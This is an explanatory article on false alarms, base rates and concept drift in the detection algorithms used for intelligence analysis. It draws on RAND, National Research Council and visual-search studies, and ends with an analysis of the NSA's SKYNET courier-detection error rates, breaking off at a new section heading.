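# False alarms and concept drift in the algorithms used for intelligence analysis

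## False alarms, concept drift and the work of the analyst

Intelligence analysis turns material such as satellite images, intercepted signals, travel records and foreign news into judgements that a government or a military commander can act on. Services collect far more material than people can look at, so they use detection algorithms to search all of it and pick out the few items that may matter. An item might be a missile launcher in a forest clearing, an underground explosion among thousands of small earthquakes, or one phone among millions. An analyst then looks at these items and decides whether they are real.

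This arrangement has two weaknesses that persist even when the algorithm is good. Because the things it searches for are so rare, most of what it picks out can be false alarms, or false positives. An algorithm that did well in testing can also get worse in use, because the world, the sensors and the opponents change after the test. Engineers call that change concept drift. It can be much harder to see than false alarms, which take up analysts' time but are in plain view.

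### Scores, thresholds and four measures

A detection algorithm scores one item at a time, such as a square of a satellite image or the call record of a phone. The more the item resembles the targets in the algorithm's training examples, the higher the score. The system then flags every item that scores above a chosen threshold. The National Research Council's *Data Mining and Information Fusion* (2008), an appendix to a study of counterterrorism and privacy for the US National Academies, notes that most data-mining methods only rank cases from least to most interesting. Police and intelligence agencies choose the threshold themselves, presumably according to how many cases they have the staff to follow up.

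Once there is a line, a target can fall above it (a true detection) or below it (a miss, or false negative), and an irrelevant item that falls above it is a false alarm. Four measures describe the result:

- The base rate is the share of all items that really are targets.
- Recall is the share of the real targets that the algorithm flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of the irrelevant items that the algorithm flags.
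- Precision is the share of the flagged items that are real targets.

Testers can measure recall and the false positive rate in a laboratory, on whatever mixture of targets and other items they have. But analysts experience precision, the share of flagged items that are targets, and this depends on the base rate. A precision figure from a test set in which half the items are targets is therefore almost useless for estimating precision in the field.

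Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. If the agency raises it, fewer irrelevant items get through and so do fewer targets.

### Why most alarms are false

If an algorithm screens a million items and 100 of them are real targets, the base rate is 0.01%. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the algorithm flags 90 of the targets and about 1,000 of the 999,900 other items. The analyst receives about 1,090 flagged items with a precision of about 8%, so about eleven in twelve are false alarms.

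With a false positive rate of 1%, about 10,000 false alarms would surround the same 90 detections, and precision would be below 1%.

None of this makes the algorithm inaccurate in the everyday sense. In the first version it gives the right answer for 99.9% of the million items. (An algorithm that never flagged anything would be right for 99.99% of them, which is why overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure when targets are rare.)

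The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that turns "how likely is a flag, given a target?" into "how likely is a target, given a flag?". Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all items that are targets and are flagged. The denominator adds the share that are flagged but are not targets. With the numbers above, 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.0009999) is about 0.083.

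Before the algorithm runs, the odds that any given item is a target are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by r / f, which is 900 here. That is strong evidence by most standards, but it raises the odds to only about 1 to 11.

The formula also shows that lowering the false positive rate can raise precision far more than improving recall can. Perfect recall would lift precision from 8% to 9%. To make half of the flagged items true positives, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 0.1% to about 0.009%, an elevenfold reduction.

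Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. The base rate is then 0.002%. Even if the software caught every intrusion, and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, precision would be 66%. Cut recall to 70% and precision falls only to 58%. The false positive rate matters far more: at one in a thousand, precision is about 2% even with perfect recall. (Axelsson's own terms are "detection rate" for recall and "Bayesian detection rate" for precision.)

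His site was hypothetical, and he could find no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so he drew on research on the operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. He took it to suggest that most people would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its signals were false. This is an extrapolation, although the arithmetic in his article is firm. By his standard, a precision of 8% would be far too low unless there were some further check between the algorithm's output and the decision.

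In pruning, an analyst or a second automatic step removes false alarms before anyone acts on them. Pruning is limited by how much of the queue analysts have time to check, and it also depends on their willingness to disagree with the machine. The National Research Council warned that a young or inexperienced analyst may find it safer to accept a computer's ranking at face value, and that agencies need procedures and incentives that make people neither too trusting nor too sceptical. According to the council, an ineffective procedure intrudes on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong, draws investigators away from real threats with false leads, and may fail to prevent an attack.

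### What changes when a concept drifts

The calculation so far depends on the assumption that the items arriving today resemble those on which the testers measured recall and the false positive rate. Concept drift is the failure of that assumption. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) defines it through the joint distribution of inputs and labels, p(X, y), which is how often each combination of the two occurs. X is what the algorithm receives (the pixels, the call record) and y is the true label (target or not). If the joint distribution differs between two moments, the concept has drifted.

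*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) sets out an equivalent definition, that a stream of data drifts if and only if the data and time are statistically dependent. In other words, there is drift if the content of an item gives any clue to when it arrived. Nearly all intelligence data drift by this definition, because satellite images show the season and intercepted messages mention the news. Much of this drift is harmless, but it matters when it affects the features a particular model relies on.

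Hinder and colleagues trace drift to changes in the observed process, its environment or the sensors. For an intelligence service, examples include an opponent adopting new equipment, snow covering the ground in winter, and a camera lens slowly degrading. Analysts will find it more useful to ask which part of the joint distribution has changed. There are three main possibilities.

The inputs may change while their meaning stays the same. *CaDrift* (2026), a paper on generating artificial drifting data, gives the example of cars in different weather: what counts as a car is the same in any conditions. But a model that learned to find vehicles in summer images can fail on vehicles under snow. This is usually called virtual drift, in which p(X) changes but p(y | X), the probability of a label given an input, does not. An agency can detect it without knowing any true labels, by comparing new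 inputs with old ones.

The base rate, p(y), may change, which alters precision even if the algorithm's recall and false positive rate remain as its testers reported. An army that mobilises puts more launchers in the field. If the 100 targets in the example became 300 and nothing else changed, the algorithm would flag 270 of them along with its 1,000 false alarms, and precision would rise from 8% to 21%. A falling base rate is probably more common. Axelsson expected the base rate in computer security to keep falling, because faster machines would write more log records and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly. If a service doubles its collection to two million items without gaining new targets, it gets 2,000 false alarms with its 90 detections, and precision falls to about 4%.

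The same input may also come to mean something else. This is real drift, a change in p(y | X). Suppose that fishing boats in a strait have always switched off their tracking transponders to hide good fishing grounds from rivals. Then a neighbouring state comes under an arms embargo, and some of the boats start to carry weapons. The gap in the transponder record looks the same, but it is now evidence of possible arms smuggling. To detect this change, an agency typically needs labelled data, which in this case means boarding some of the boats. In intelligence, such ground truth, the confirmed answers used to judge detections, may arrive months late or not at all.

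Cerqueira and colleagues point out that these categories overlap. If an army begins to build its missile launchers to look like container lorries, both the appearance of the targets and the meaning of an image that shows a container lorry change. Hinder and colleagues note that authors also use the terms differently. Some keep "concept drift" for real drift and call the virtual kind "data drift", while others call any sudden change a "concept shift". The broad sense of concept drift, any change in the joint distribution, is more practical here because an agency that sees its results getting worse seldom knows at first which part of the distribution has changed.

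Drift can follow several patterns over time, and the pattern affects how quickly anyone can react. In sudden drift, one distribution replaces another at once, as when an opponent changes all its radio procedures overnight. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist while the new one slowly takes over. An army that replaces one type of lorry with another over two years would produce this pattern. In incremental drift, a single distribution changes continuously, as with the degrading lens. In recurring drift, an old state comes back, as with winter snow or annual military exercises. A model retrained on the latest three months of summer images may have lost what it learned from earlier winter images.

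In *Machine Learning for Intelligence*, a study for armasuisse, the Swiss federal office for defence procurement, Voutaz (2025) treats drift as normal in the models that intelligence services use. He writes that any model that processes data from a sensor sensitive to its surroundings will suffer from it. For example, models that detect objects in thermal surveillance images do much worse when temperature and humidity change with the seasons. Language models trained on past facts also give outdated suggestions about current events, which he considers particularly troublesome for intelligence analysis.

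The usual remedy is to retrain the model, or to add a newly trained one to a group of older ones. Voutaz observes that this takes a lot of data and energy, especially for foundation models, the very large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and image generators. He also found no comprehensive benchmark that would let an intelligence service compare how prone modern models are to drift, and he called for methods that detect it automatically during use. The benchmark that Cerqueira and colleagues published a year later compares methods for detecting drift in data streams, not how prone different models are to it. The Swiss study is a general review for a wide readership and contains no measurements of its own. It is good evidence that a defence ministry's researchers regard drift as a current problem, but it does not show how much performance any working intelligence system loses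 to drift.

### Drift that shows and drift that does not

Besides the size of the loss, it matters whether anyone notices it. This depends on which of the algorithm's two rates has changed, and the worked example can be extended to show why.

Suppose first that the background changes. A new satellite camera, or the first snow, makes many harmless objects look a little like targets, and the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The algorithm now raises about 5,000 false alarms, and the queue grows from about 1,090 items to about 5,100. Analysts notice on the first morning. They fall behind and complain, and somebody looks for the cause.

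Now suppose the targets change instead. The opponent covers the launchers with new camouflage nets, and recall falls from 90% to 45%. The algorithm now flags 45 launchers along with the same 1,000 false alarms, so the queue shrinks from about 1,090 items to about 1,045. The service misses another 45 launchers, and the only immediate sign is a slightly lighter workload.

| Situation | Real targets | True detections | False alarms | Queue | Precision | Misses |
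|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8.3% | 10 |
| Background changes | 100 | 90 | 5,000 | 5,090 | 1.8% | 10 |
| Targets change | 100 | 45 | 1,000 | 1,045 | 4.3% | 55 |
| Half the targets leave | 50 | 45 | 1,000 | 1,045 | 4.3% | 5 |

A fall of 45 items is well within ordinary variation. If false alarms occur independently, chance alone makes a queue of this length vary by about 33 items (roughly the square root of its size) from one batch to the next. Real queues vary more, since a storm or a public holiday affects many items at once. Averaging over many batches would reveal the drop, but only if the false positive rate stayed constant. A rise from 0.1% to 0.1045% would add 45 false alarms and cancel the drop.

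After removing the false alarms from the queue, analysts would have 45 confirmed targets where they used to have 90, and they might notice the drop. This assumes that they can confirm every target in the queue, which is often optimistic in intelligence. Even then, they could not tell from the flagged items whether the opponent had withdrawn the missing launchers or hidden them. As the last row of the table shows, if the opponent had withdrawn half of its launchers and the algorithm still worked exactly as tested, the queue would have the same length, the same number of true detections and the same precision. The comfortable interpretation is that the threat has receded.

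The unflagged items also reveal little about a fall in recall. In the example, 99.999% of them are harmless at the tested recall, and more than 99.99% still are after recall has halved. Axelsson found the same in his own equations and called it the base-rate fallacy in reverse. When targets are rare enough, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, whatever the recall. Comparing new inputs with old ones does not help much either, because if only the targets have changed, at most 100 items in the million look different.

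Visible drift can also become silent drift. When the queue grows to 5,100, the quickest remedy is to raise the threshold until the queue returns to its old length. This reduces false alarms but also lowers recall, by an amount that nobody can determine from the queue.

Pruning can remove false alarms but cannot recover misses, because analysts examine only what the algorithm has flagged. Finding out whether recall has held up requires monitoring, which means continuing to measure the algorithm's inputs, outputs and errors after it has gone into service. A good test result beforehand is no substitute. Cross-validation, the standard procedure, trains a model on one part of the available data and tests it on another. The National Research Council cautioned that this does not measure a model's value for future data, because the training data seldom reflect change over time. Terrorists could also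 adjust their behaviour once a method was in use, so the council wanted constant re-evaluation after deployment. NIST, the US standards institute, likewise describes monitoring AI systems in general after deployment as "a crucial practice". Statistical tests for drift can automate part of the work, but they also raise false alarms.

Misses are harder to measure than false alarms. An agency can count false alarms fairly easily by investigating a sample of the flagged cases, though this takes staff time. For misses, the council suggested reviewing a sample of the cases that the algorithm had ranked as uninteresting, but admitted that the chance of finding any was remote. In the worked example, even after recall has halved, only 55 of the roughly 999,000 unflagged items are targets, about one in 18,000. Reviewers would have to go through more than 50,000 unflagged items, about fifty times the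 normal queue, to have a 95% chance of finding a single target. A sample concentrated just below the threshold would probably do better, provided the changed targets still score nearly as high as they used to, which they will not if their camouflage is good.

The council used airport baggage screening as a contrasting case, in which results are easier to check because inspectors can open any bag. Travellers pack forbidden items often enough, sometimes by accident, to supply plenty of examples, and authorities can plant more where there are too few. Planting known targets is a simple way to measure recall, and an intelligence service could do something similar with artificial images of launchers or invented travel records. The council knew of no data set that covered both terrorists and ordinary people and labelled them correctly, and it listed fictitious cases among the possible substitutes.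 But planted targets reflect what the testers believe targets look like. If the opponent has changed its camouflage without the testers knowing, the algorithm will keep finding the planted launchers while missing the real ones.

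## How much of an algorithm's output an analyst can check

Analysts have limited time for pruning. Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) modelled the effects of that limit in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*. They wrote it for the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, and the US Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored the work. Their model uses an algorithm's error rates and the number of items an analyst can read in a day to calculate how many useful items the analyst will find. In the model, the better of two algorithms can become the worse one when an office gains or loses staff.

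### Why RAND prices a false alarm but not a miss

Ish and colleagues sort AI systems in intelligence by what happens to their output next, which gives them four functions:

- Evaluation support helps managers judge the intelligence process itself, for example by classifying reports to show which national priorities the collectors are covering.
- Automated analysis transforms data without human supervision. A program that transcribes, translates and summarises intercepted conversations does this.
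- Information prioritization directs an analyst to the reports or images most worth reading.
- Collection support helps decide what to collect next, such as where to point a camera after an intercepted signal.

A single product can perform several of these functions. The detection algorithms described so far mostly perform information prioritization, where the harm from a false alarm is fairly easy to state because the analyst loses the minutes spent on a useless item. In collection support, a false alarm wastes sensor time instead. In the other two categories, an error may lead a government to misread a situation or an agency to cut the wrong programme. RAND found no way to measure the harm from such errors without first working out what intelligence as a whole contributes to national security.

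Even in information prioritization, the harm from a miss is hard to estimate. If an analyst never sees a report, somebody would have to estimate how much it would have changed the analyst's assessment, and then how much the changed assessment would have affected a decision. Businesses can often make the equivalent calculation. An advertiser knows the price of an advert and the profit on a sale, so it can give every correct and incorrect prediction a dollar value and choose the algorithm with the highest expected profit. Ish and colleagues at RAND doubt that this carries over to intelligence. They give the example of a missile warning system on a military base, where a false alarm disrupts the day's operations, while a miss can kill people and destroy equipment. They don't add these losses together because the losses are in different units.

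The model sets a limit on analysts' reading time and calculates how many useful items remain unread when that time runs out. Officials then decide whether they can accept that number or want to pay for more reading. This avoids inventing a figure for the harm done by missing a missile launcher. However, the model counts every useful item equally, a simplification RAND acknowledges. A report that warns of an attack counts the same as one that adds a minor detail to a file.

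RAND objects to requiring only that an algorithm make no more errors than the people it replaces, partly because equal error rates do not guarantee equal risks if the volume of work also changes. Suppose a team checks a random sample of intelligence reports for objectivity, and a low mark has consequences for the author. If a program with the same error rate checks every report instead, more authors will receive an undeserved low mark, and the office that hears their appeals will need more staff.

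### From error rates to useful reports

In the model, N items arrive each day and a share b of them is useful. The algorithm flags items with recall r and false positive rate f. The analyst has time to review M items, which is fewer than N. The analyst reads flagged items first, in random order, and if any time is left goes on to unflagged items, again at random. (RAND uses other letters; these match the formula for precision given earlier.)

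The share of all items that the algorithm flags is

λ = b × r + (1 − b) × f

so the analyst faces a queue of λN flagged items. If the analyst cannot finish that queue, M is at most λN, and the expected number of useful items found is

found = precision × M

If the analyst finishes the queue with time to spare, the number is

found = b × r × N + (M − λN) × (1 − r) × b / (1 − λ)

The first term is the number of useful items that the algorithm flagged. The second is the number of items the analyst can still read after the flagged ones, multiplied by the share of unflagged items that are useful, which is normally tiny. RAND derives these as averages that hold when N is large. They also require recall to be higher than the false positive rate, because otherwise the analyst would do better to read the unflagged items.

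For example, two algorithms might each screen 10,000 reports, of which 100 are useful. System A has high recall but raises many false alarms. System B misses more useful reports but flags far fewer reports overall.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 2% |
| Flagged reports | 1,080 | 258 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 23.3% |
| Useful reports left unflagged | 10 in 8,920 | 40 in 9,742 |
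| Found when analysts read 500 | 42 | 61 |
| Found when analysts read 2,000 | 91 | 67 |

If the analysts have time to read 500 reports, they get through less than half of A's queue. About 8.3% of the reports they read are useful, so they find about 42 and leave about 48 more unread in the queue. B's queue has only 258 reports, so they can read all of it and find all 60 of its true detections. If they then read 242 unflagged reports, they find about one more useful report.

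When analysts have time to read 2,000 reports, those using A can finish its long queue, which contains 90 true detections, and find one more useful report among the unflagged ones. Those using B run out of flagged reports and read 1,742 unflagged ones, of which about one in 240 is useful, so they find seven more. The two systems yield the same number of useful reports at a capacity of about 744. Without any algorithm, the analysts would find 5 useful reports in 500 and 20 in 2,000, so either system is a large improvement.

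The usual summary figures don't predict this reversal. B classifies 97.6% of all reports correctly and A 90%, whatever the size of the staff. In RAND's own example, ten of each day's 10,000 images are useful, and an analyst can view 100. A system with 98% accuracy and 62% recall leads the analyst to three useful images a day. A system with 99% accuracy but only 10% recall leads the analyst to one.

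### Matching the threshold to the working day

A and B could be the same algorithm with a low threshold and a high one, in which case the agency can also choose any threshold in between. RAND's rule is that the best threshold flags exactly as many items as the analysts can review.

If an algorithm flags more reports than analysts can read, they read a random part of the queue, when a higher threshold would have given them a queue with a larger share of useful reports. If it flags fewer, they spend the rest of the day on unflagged reports with no help from the algorithm. In the example, suppose A and B are the same algorithm at two thresholds, and A flags everything B does. Analysts with time for 500 reports could read the 258 that B flags, then 242 of the other 822 on A's list. Those 822 include 30 useful reports, so the analysts would find about 69 useful reports overall, compared with 42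 at A's threshold and 61 at B's. A threshold that flags exactly 500 should do at least as well.

The mathematical condition is that recall, plotted against the share of items flagged, forms a curve that keeps getting flatter, which means that each further slice of items a lower threshold lets in must contain fewer useful items than the slice before. Ish and colleagues expect this to hold in most cases, since engineers have ways to repair a classifier that violates it. At the best threshold, the share of useful items that the analysts find equals the algorithm's recall. An analyst who can see the scores and reads from the top of the list until the day ends follows the same rule without setting a threshold.

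RAND demonstrated the effect with a language model trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora, and treated 15% of the pairs as useful. When the analyst could review 40% of the items, the share of useful ones found ranged from 40% to nearly 100%, depending on the threshold. Reading at random would find 40%. These gains are a poor guide to what an intelligence service could expect, because targets such as missile launchers in satellite images make up far less than 15% of the material.

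The best threshold also changes with the workload. Suppose analysts can read 1,000 reports a day. At first A is the better choice because it gives them 83 useful reports, while B gives them 63. Then the service doubles its collection to 20,000 reports without gaining any useful ones, and both algorithms keep the same recall and false positive rate. A now flags 2,080 reports, and the 1,000 that analysts read contain only about 43 useful ones, while B still gives them 61.

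RAND advises agencies to re-evaluate their systems regularly and retune them where necessary. Narrowly, this means measuring performance again on new test data, since an adversary may, for example, field a new model of tank after the algorithm has gone into service. More broadly, an agency should check whether analysts still use the system as its designers expected and still have as much time to use it.

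Retesting can also mislead. A system with a true accuracy of 67.5% may label 72 of 100 test images correctly by chance. If testers measure accuracy separately for ten types of tank, each with a 95% margin of error, the chance that at least one true value lies outside its margin is as high as 40%. Systems that keep learning in service can also get worse before they get better, so a good result in March does not guarantee that a system will perform as well in June.

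The threshold rule can hide drift in the data. If an agency keeps adjusting the threshold so that analysts can always check the whole queue in a working day, it loses the warning that a growing queue would have given. This makes RAND's advice on testing more important for that agency.

### Whether analysts recognise what they read

RAND's formulas count a useful item as found once the analyst has opened it. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects on a screen. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers searched displays somewhat like those at airport baggage checks. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did, according to the summary in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck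 and Mitroff, 2007). Psychologists call this rise in missed targets the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate.

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of these misses were mistaken key presses. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among 3 to 18 photographs of toys, birds, clothes and other objects. Each person saw 1,400 displays, in blocks where 50%, 10% or 2% of the displays contained a tool. Ten people could not change their answers, and they missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools in the three blocks, respectively. The other ten could press a key during the next display to reverse their last answer. Before these corrections, their error rates were similar to the first group's, but after them they missed only 4%, 10% and 10% of the tools.

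This suggests that people often notice the target just after they have pressed "no". The second group still missed more when tools were rare, and ten people are too few to rule out a real difference, so this is weaker evidence that prevalence stops mattering once people can correct themselves. Haste does not fully explain the misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and other researchers later tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that raised the detection of rare targets was short bursts in which targets were frequent and people learned whether each answer was right, and it also raised false alarms.

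The most comprehensive evidence comes from *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other objects, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person demands before answering "yes". The criterion is the human counterpart of an algorithm's threshold. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to answer "yes", by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. An analyst who has rejected fifty false alarms in a row may therefore be as able as ever to recognise a launcher but demand more evidence before reporting one.

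The size of that shift is less certain than its existence. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may indicate publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons had enough data to include. Caruso and colleagues also found a stronger effect when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Intelligence analysts seldom get such feedback, so many laboratory results probably overstate the effect for them.

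Working without feedback may cause a different problem. In some experiments, people sorting items one at a time widened a category as its members became rarer. Caruso and colleagues describe this as prevalence-induced concept change, roughly the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. In visual search, withholding feedback has more often weakened people's reluctance to say "yes" without reversing it. If the widening occurred in an intelligence office, analysts who rarely saw real launchers would begin to accept doubtful ones. Their judgments would then drift as well, and a test of the algorithm alone would not detect it.

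Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a separate session, where half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in ordinary work than in the special session. This is unusually good evidence because the cases were the same and the ordinary setting was real. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite an earlier radiological study that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. They thought haste was less likely to cause misses in radiology, where a reader may spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, than in baggage screening, where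 it takes 3 to 5 seconds. On that view, an analyst who studies each satellite image for several minutes should be less prone to such misses than one who clears hundreds of flagged squares in an hour.

How rarely a particular kind of target appears also affects whether people spot it. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyses millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Phone players have little at stake, and the rarest items may have been harder to see for other reasons. But the finding gives reason to doubt that analysts will catch what a drifting algorithm no longer recognises, because an opponent's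 newest equipment is missing from the algorithm's training examples and is also what analysts have seen least often.

Fleck and Mitroff's miss rates allow a rough estimate of how many launchers analysts would overlook in the earlier example. The algorithm flagged 90 of 100 launchers, and its precision fell from 8.3% to 1.8% when the background changed. The table counted ten misses in both cases. Suppose that analysts read the whole queue and miss 19% of the real launchers in it before the change and 31% after it, the rates Fleck and Mitroff found at 10% and 2% prevalence. They would overlook about 17 launchers before the change and 28 after it, so total misses, including the algorithm's ten, would rise from 27 to 38. The numbers are only illustrative because the rates come from students looking for tools, but they show how drift that visibly increases false alarms could also cause analysts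 to miss more real launchers without noticing.

Planting known launchers in the queue might be a partial remedy, as the bursts of frequent targets suggest. It would measure how many launchers the analysts recognise, and might also keep them from becoming too reluctant to report one. But it would cause some extra false alarms, and analysts would spend time on the planted items.

### Accepting a wrong suggestion and rejecting a right one

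People in visual search experiments usually judge for themselves, whereas an analyst working through an algorithm's queue already knows the algorithm's output. People tend to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it, which is called automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest experimental estimate from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, and each image came with a grade that they believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

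The experimenters invented the suggestions, so the study measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, and they might respond differently to a working system. Dratsch's readers also began with a run of perfect advice, whereas an analyst whose queue has a precision of 8% sees the algorithm proved wrong about eleven times out of twelve and so has more reason to distrust it. Automation bias seems more dangerous where a system is usually right, or where checking its claims takes so long that analysts seldom catch its errors.

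Distrusting an algorithm also leads to mistakes. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examines screening in which an AI system read each case first and a person read it second. The second readers missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings. The AI had correctly flagged 13 of these and missed the other 32. Analysts who prune an algorithm's alerts can likewise discard true detections along with false alarms, and an agency that counts only the algorithm's errors will not see this loss.

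People's accuracy can depend on when they see the algorithm's output. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compares two ways of showing computer marks on mammograms. Some participants saw the marks from the start, while others searched the image first, then saw the marks and could confirm or change their answer. Searching first led to fewer misses overall without more false alarms. When the marks were correct, though, people who searched first did slightly worse, missing 11% of the cancers, compared with 6% for those who saw the marks from the start.

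Intelligence analysts could copy this only in part. They could examine a flagged satellite image before seeing which spot the algorithm had marked, but they would still know that the algorithm had chosen the image. They also would not have time to search all 10,000 images first, which is why they use an algorithm.

The participants in these experiments were students, radiologists, players of a phone game and other volunteers, so applying the results to intelligence analysts is an extrapolation. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND study, does concern analysts, but it makes recommendations and is not an experiment. It advises the US Department of the Air Force to plan for the possibility that analysts' skills will atrophy as they adopt AI, perhaps by building data sets on which analysts can practise recognising useful material.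 If the department mixed some of that material into the daily queue without identifying it, it could also measure how often analysts dismiss a correct flag.

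## Screening whole populations through phone and passenger records

A false alarm in a satellite image wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but one about a person can lead to surveillance, questioning at an airport or, at worst, an air strike. Three programmes have screened large populations to find a small number of people. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, used SKYNET to search Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. Police units in the European Union compare air passengers' bookings with watch lists and risk criteria. Lavender marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, according to Israeli intelligence officers. The evidence is uneven. Leaked slides describe SKYNET, official statistics and a court judgment describe the European scheme, and Lavender is known mostly from anonymous testimony that the Israeli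 military disputes.

### Card thieves and terrorists

In *Entries Tagged "false positives"*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that data mining suits credit card fraud much better than terrorism. Many card thieves buy luxury goods and things that are easy to resell, and the bank can resolve a false alarm with one phone call to the cardholder. Terrorist plots are very rare and have no well-defined profile, so he expects even a very accurate system to produce too many false alarms to be useful.

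*Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Schneier, 2012) gives an example in which one person in a million is about to commit an attack and software classifies 99.99% of people correctly. The software would raise about 100 false alarms for each attacker.

Whether such a system is useless depends on what happens to the people it flags. If police arrest them all, they make 100 wrongful arrests for each attacker, which is intolerable. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each person's records, checking the same list takes about two working days, but the agency still intrudes on the privacy of 100 innocent people. The argument over SKYNET was largely about which of these situations applied.

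### Seven phones and 55 million

The Intercept (2015) published two NSA presentations about SKYNET leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The more detailed one, NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), dates from June 2012. Al-Qaeda's leaders sent messages by courier, and the CIA had found Osama bin Laden by tracking a courier. The NSA's researchers asked whether they could use a handful of known courier phones to find others that "behave similarly". They scored about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and had never left Pakistan and Afghanistan, rather than following chains of calls from known suspects.

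NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), the second presentation, lists the behaviours that interested the agency. Some concerned travel, such as regular visits to particular places, overnight trips, airport visits, and journeys from Peshawar to Lahore and back. Others concerned the phone itself: low use, incoming calls only, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and frequent powering down. The courier experiment used 80 such features for each phone.

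The researchers had seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM identities from known couriers to use for training. They left out each pair in turn, trained the algorithm on the other six and checked how highly it scored the missing one. For comparison, they used 100,000 random Pakistani phones, whose users they assumed were not couriers.

Their first algorithm averaged the features of the known couriers and scored every other phone by its distance from that average, called the centroid. It performed badly, and they then tried a random forest, which builds many decision trees on random parts of the data. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a phone, and the forest combines the trees' results into a score. The NSA reported the false positive rate at the threshold where each algorithm missed half of the couriers. The last column of the table is that rate multiplied by 55 million.

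| Algorithm | Training phones | False positive rate at 50% misses | Implied false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid, all features | 7 couriers | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest | 7 couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest | 7 couriers and phones from NSA reports | 0.008% | 4,400 |

The additional training phones in the last row came from a search of the agency's own intelligence reports for the word "courier". The researchers kept only mobile phones with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these phones cut the false positive rate by a factor of more than twenty, but it probably taught the algorithm the analysts' existing idea of how a courier travels, which would have made couriers with different habits harder to find.

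Nobody knows how many of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers. If 100 did, the best version would have flagged 50 of them along with 4,400 other phones, for a precision of about 1.1%. If 1,000 did, precision would have been about 10%.

Both error rates were also uncertain because they were based on small counts. Half of seven phones is three or four, and a detector that finds four out of seven could have a true recall of anywhere from about 18% to 90%. A false positive rate of 0.008% means eight of the 100,000 comparison phones, so chance alone could plausibly put the number of false alarms among 55 million phones anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700.

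The additional training phones made the results slightly worse on one measure, the mean reciprocal rank, which fell from about 1/10 to 1/14. This measure divides one by each held-out courier's position in the ranking and averages the results, so a perfect score is 1. If the average covers the seven held-out phones, no courier came first in either version, because a single first place would have raised the average to at least 1/7.

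The researchers concentrated on the top 500 of the 4,400 phones on the list. Of these, 21 were already "tasked", meaning the NSA had singled them out for surveillance. A random selection of 500 would have contained 0.64 such phones on average. The version trained on only seven phones had found five. The agency concluded that it was "on the right track".

This suggests that the scores were related to what analysts already found suspicious. But a phone under surveillance does not necessarily belong to a courier. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included alleged members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's own intelligence service, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". Some of the additional training phones may also have been under surveillance. If the researchers left those phones in the ranking, part of the improvement from five to 21 came from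 finding phones that the algorithm had been trained on.

### The journalist near the top of the list

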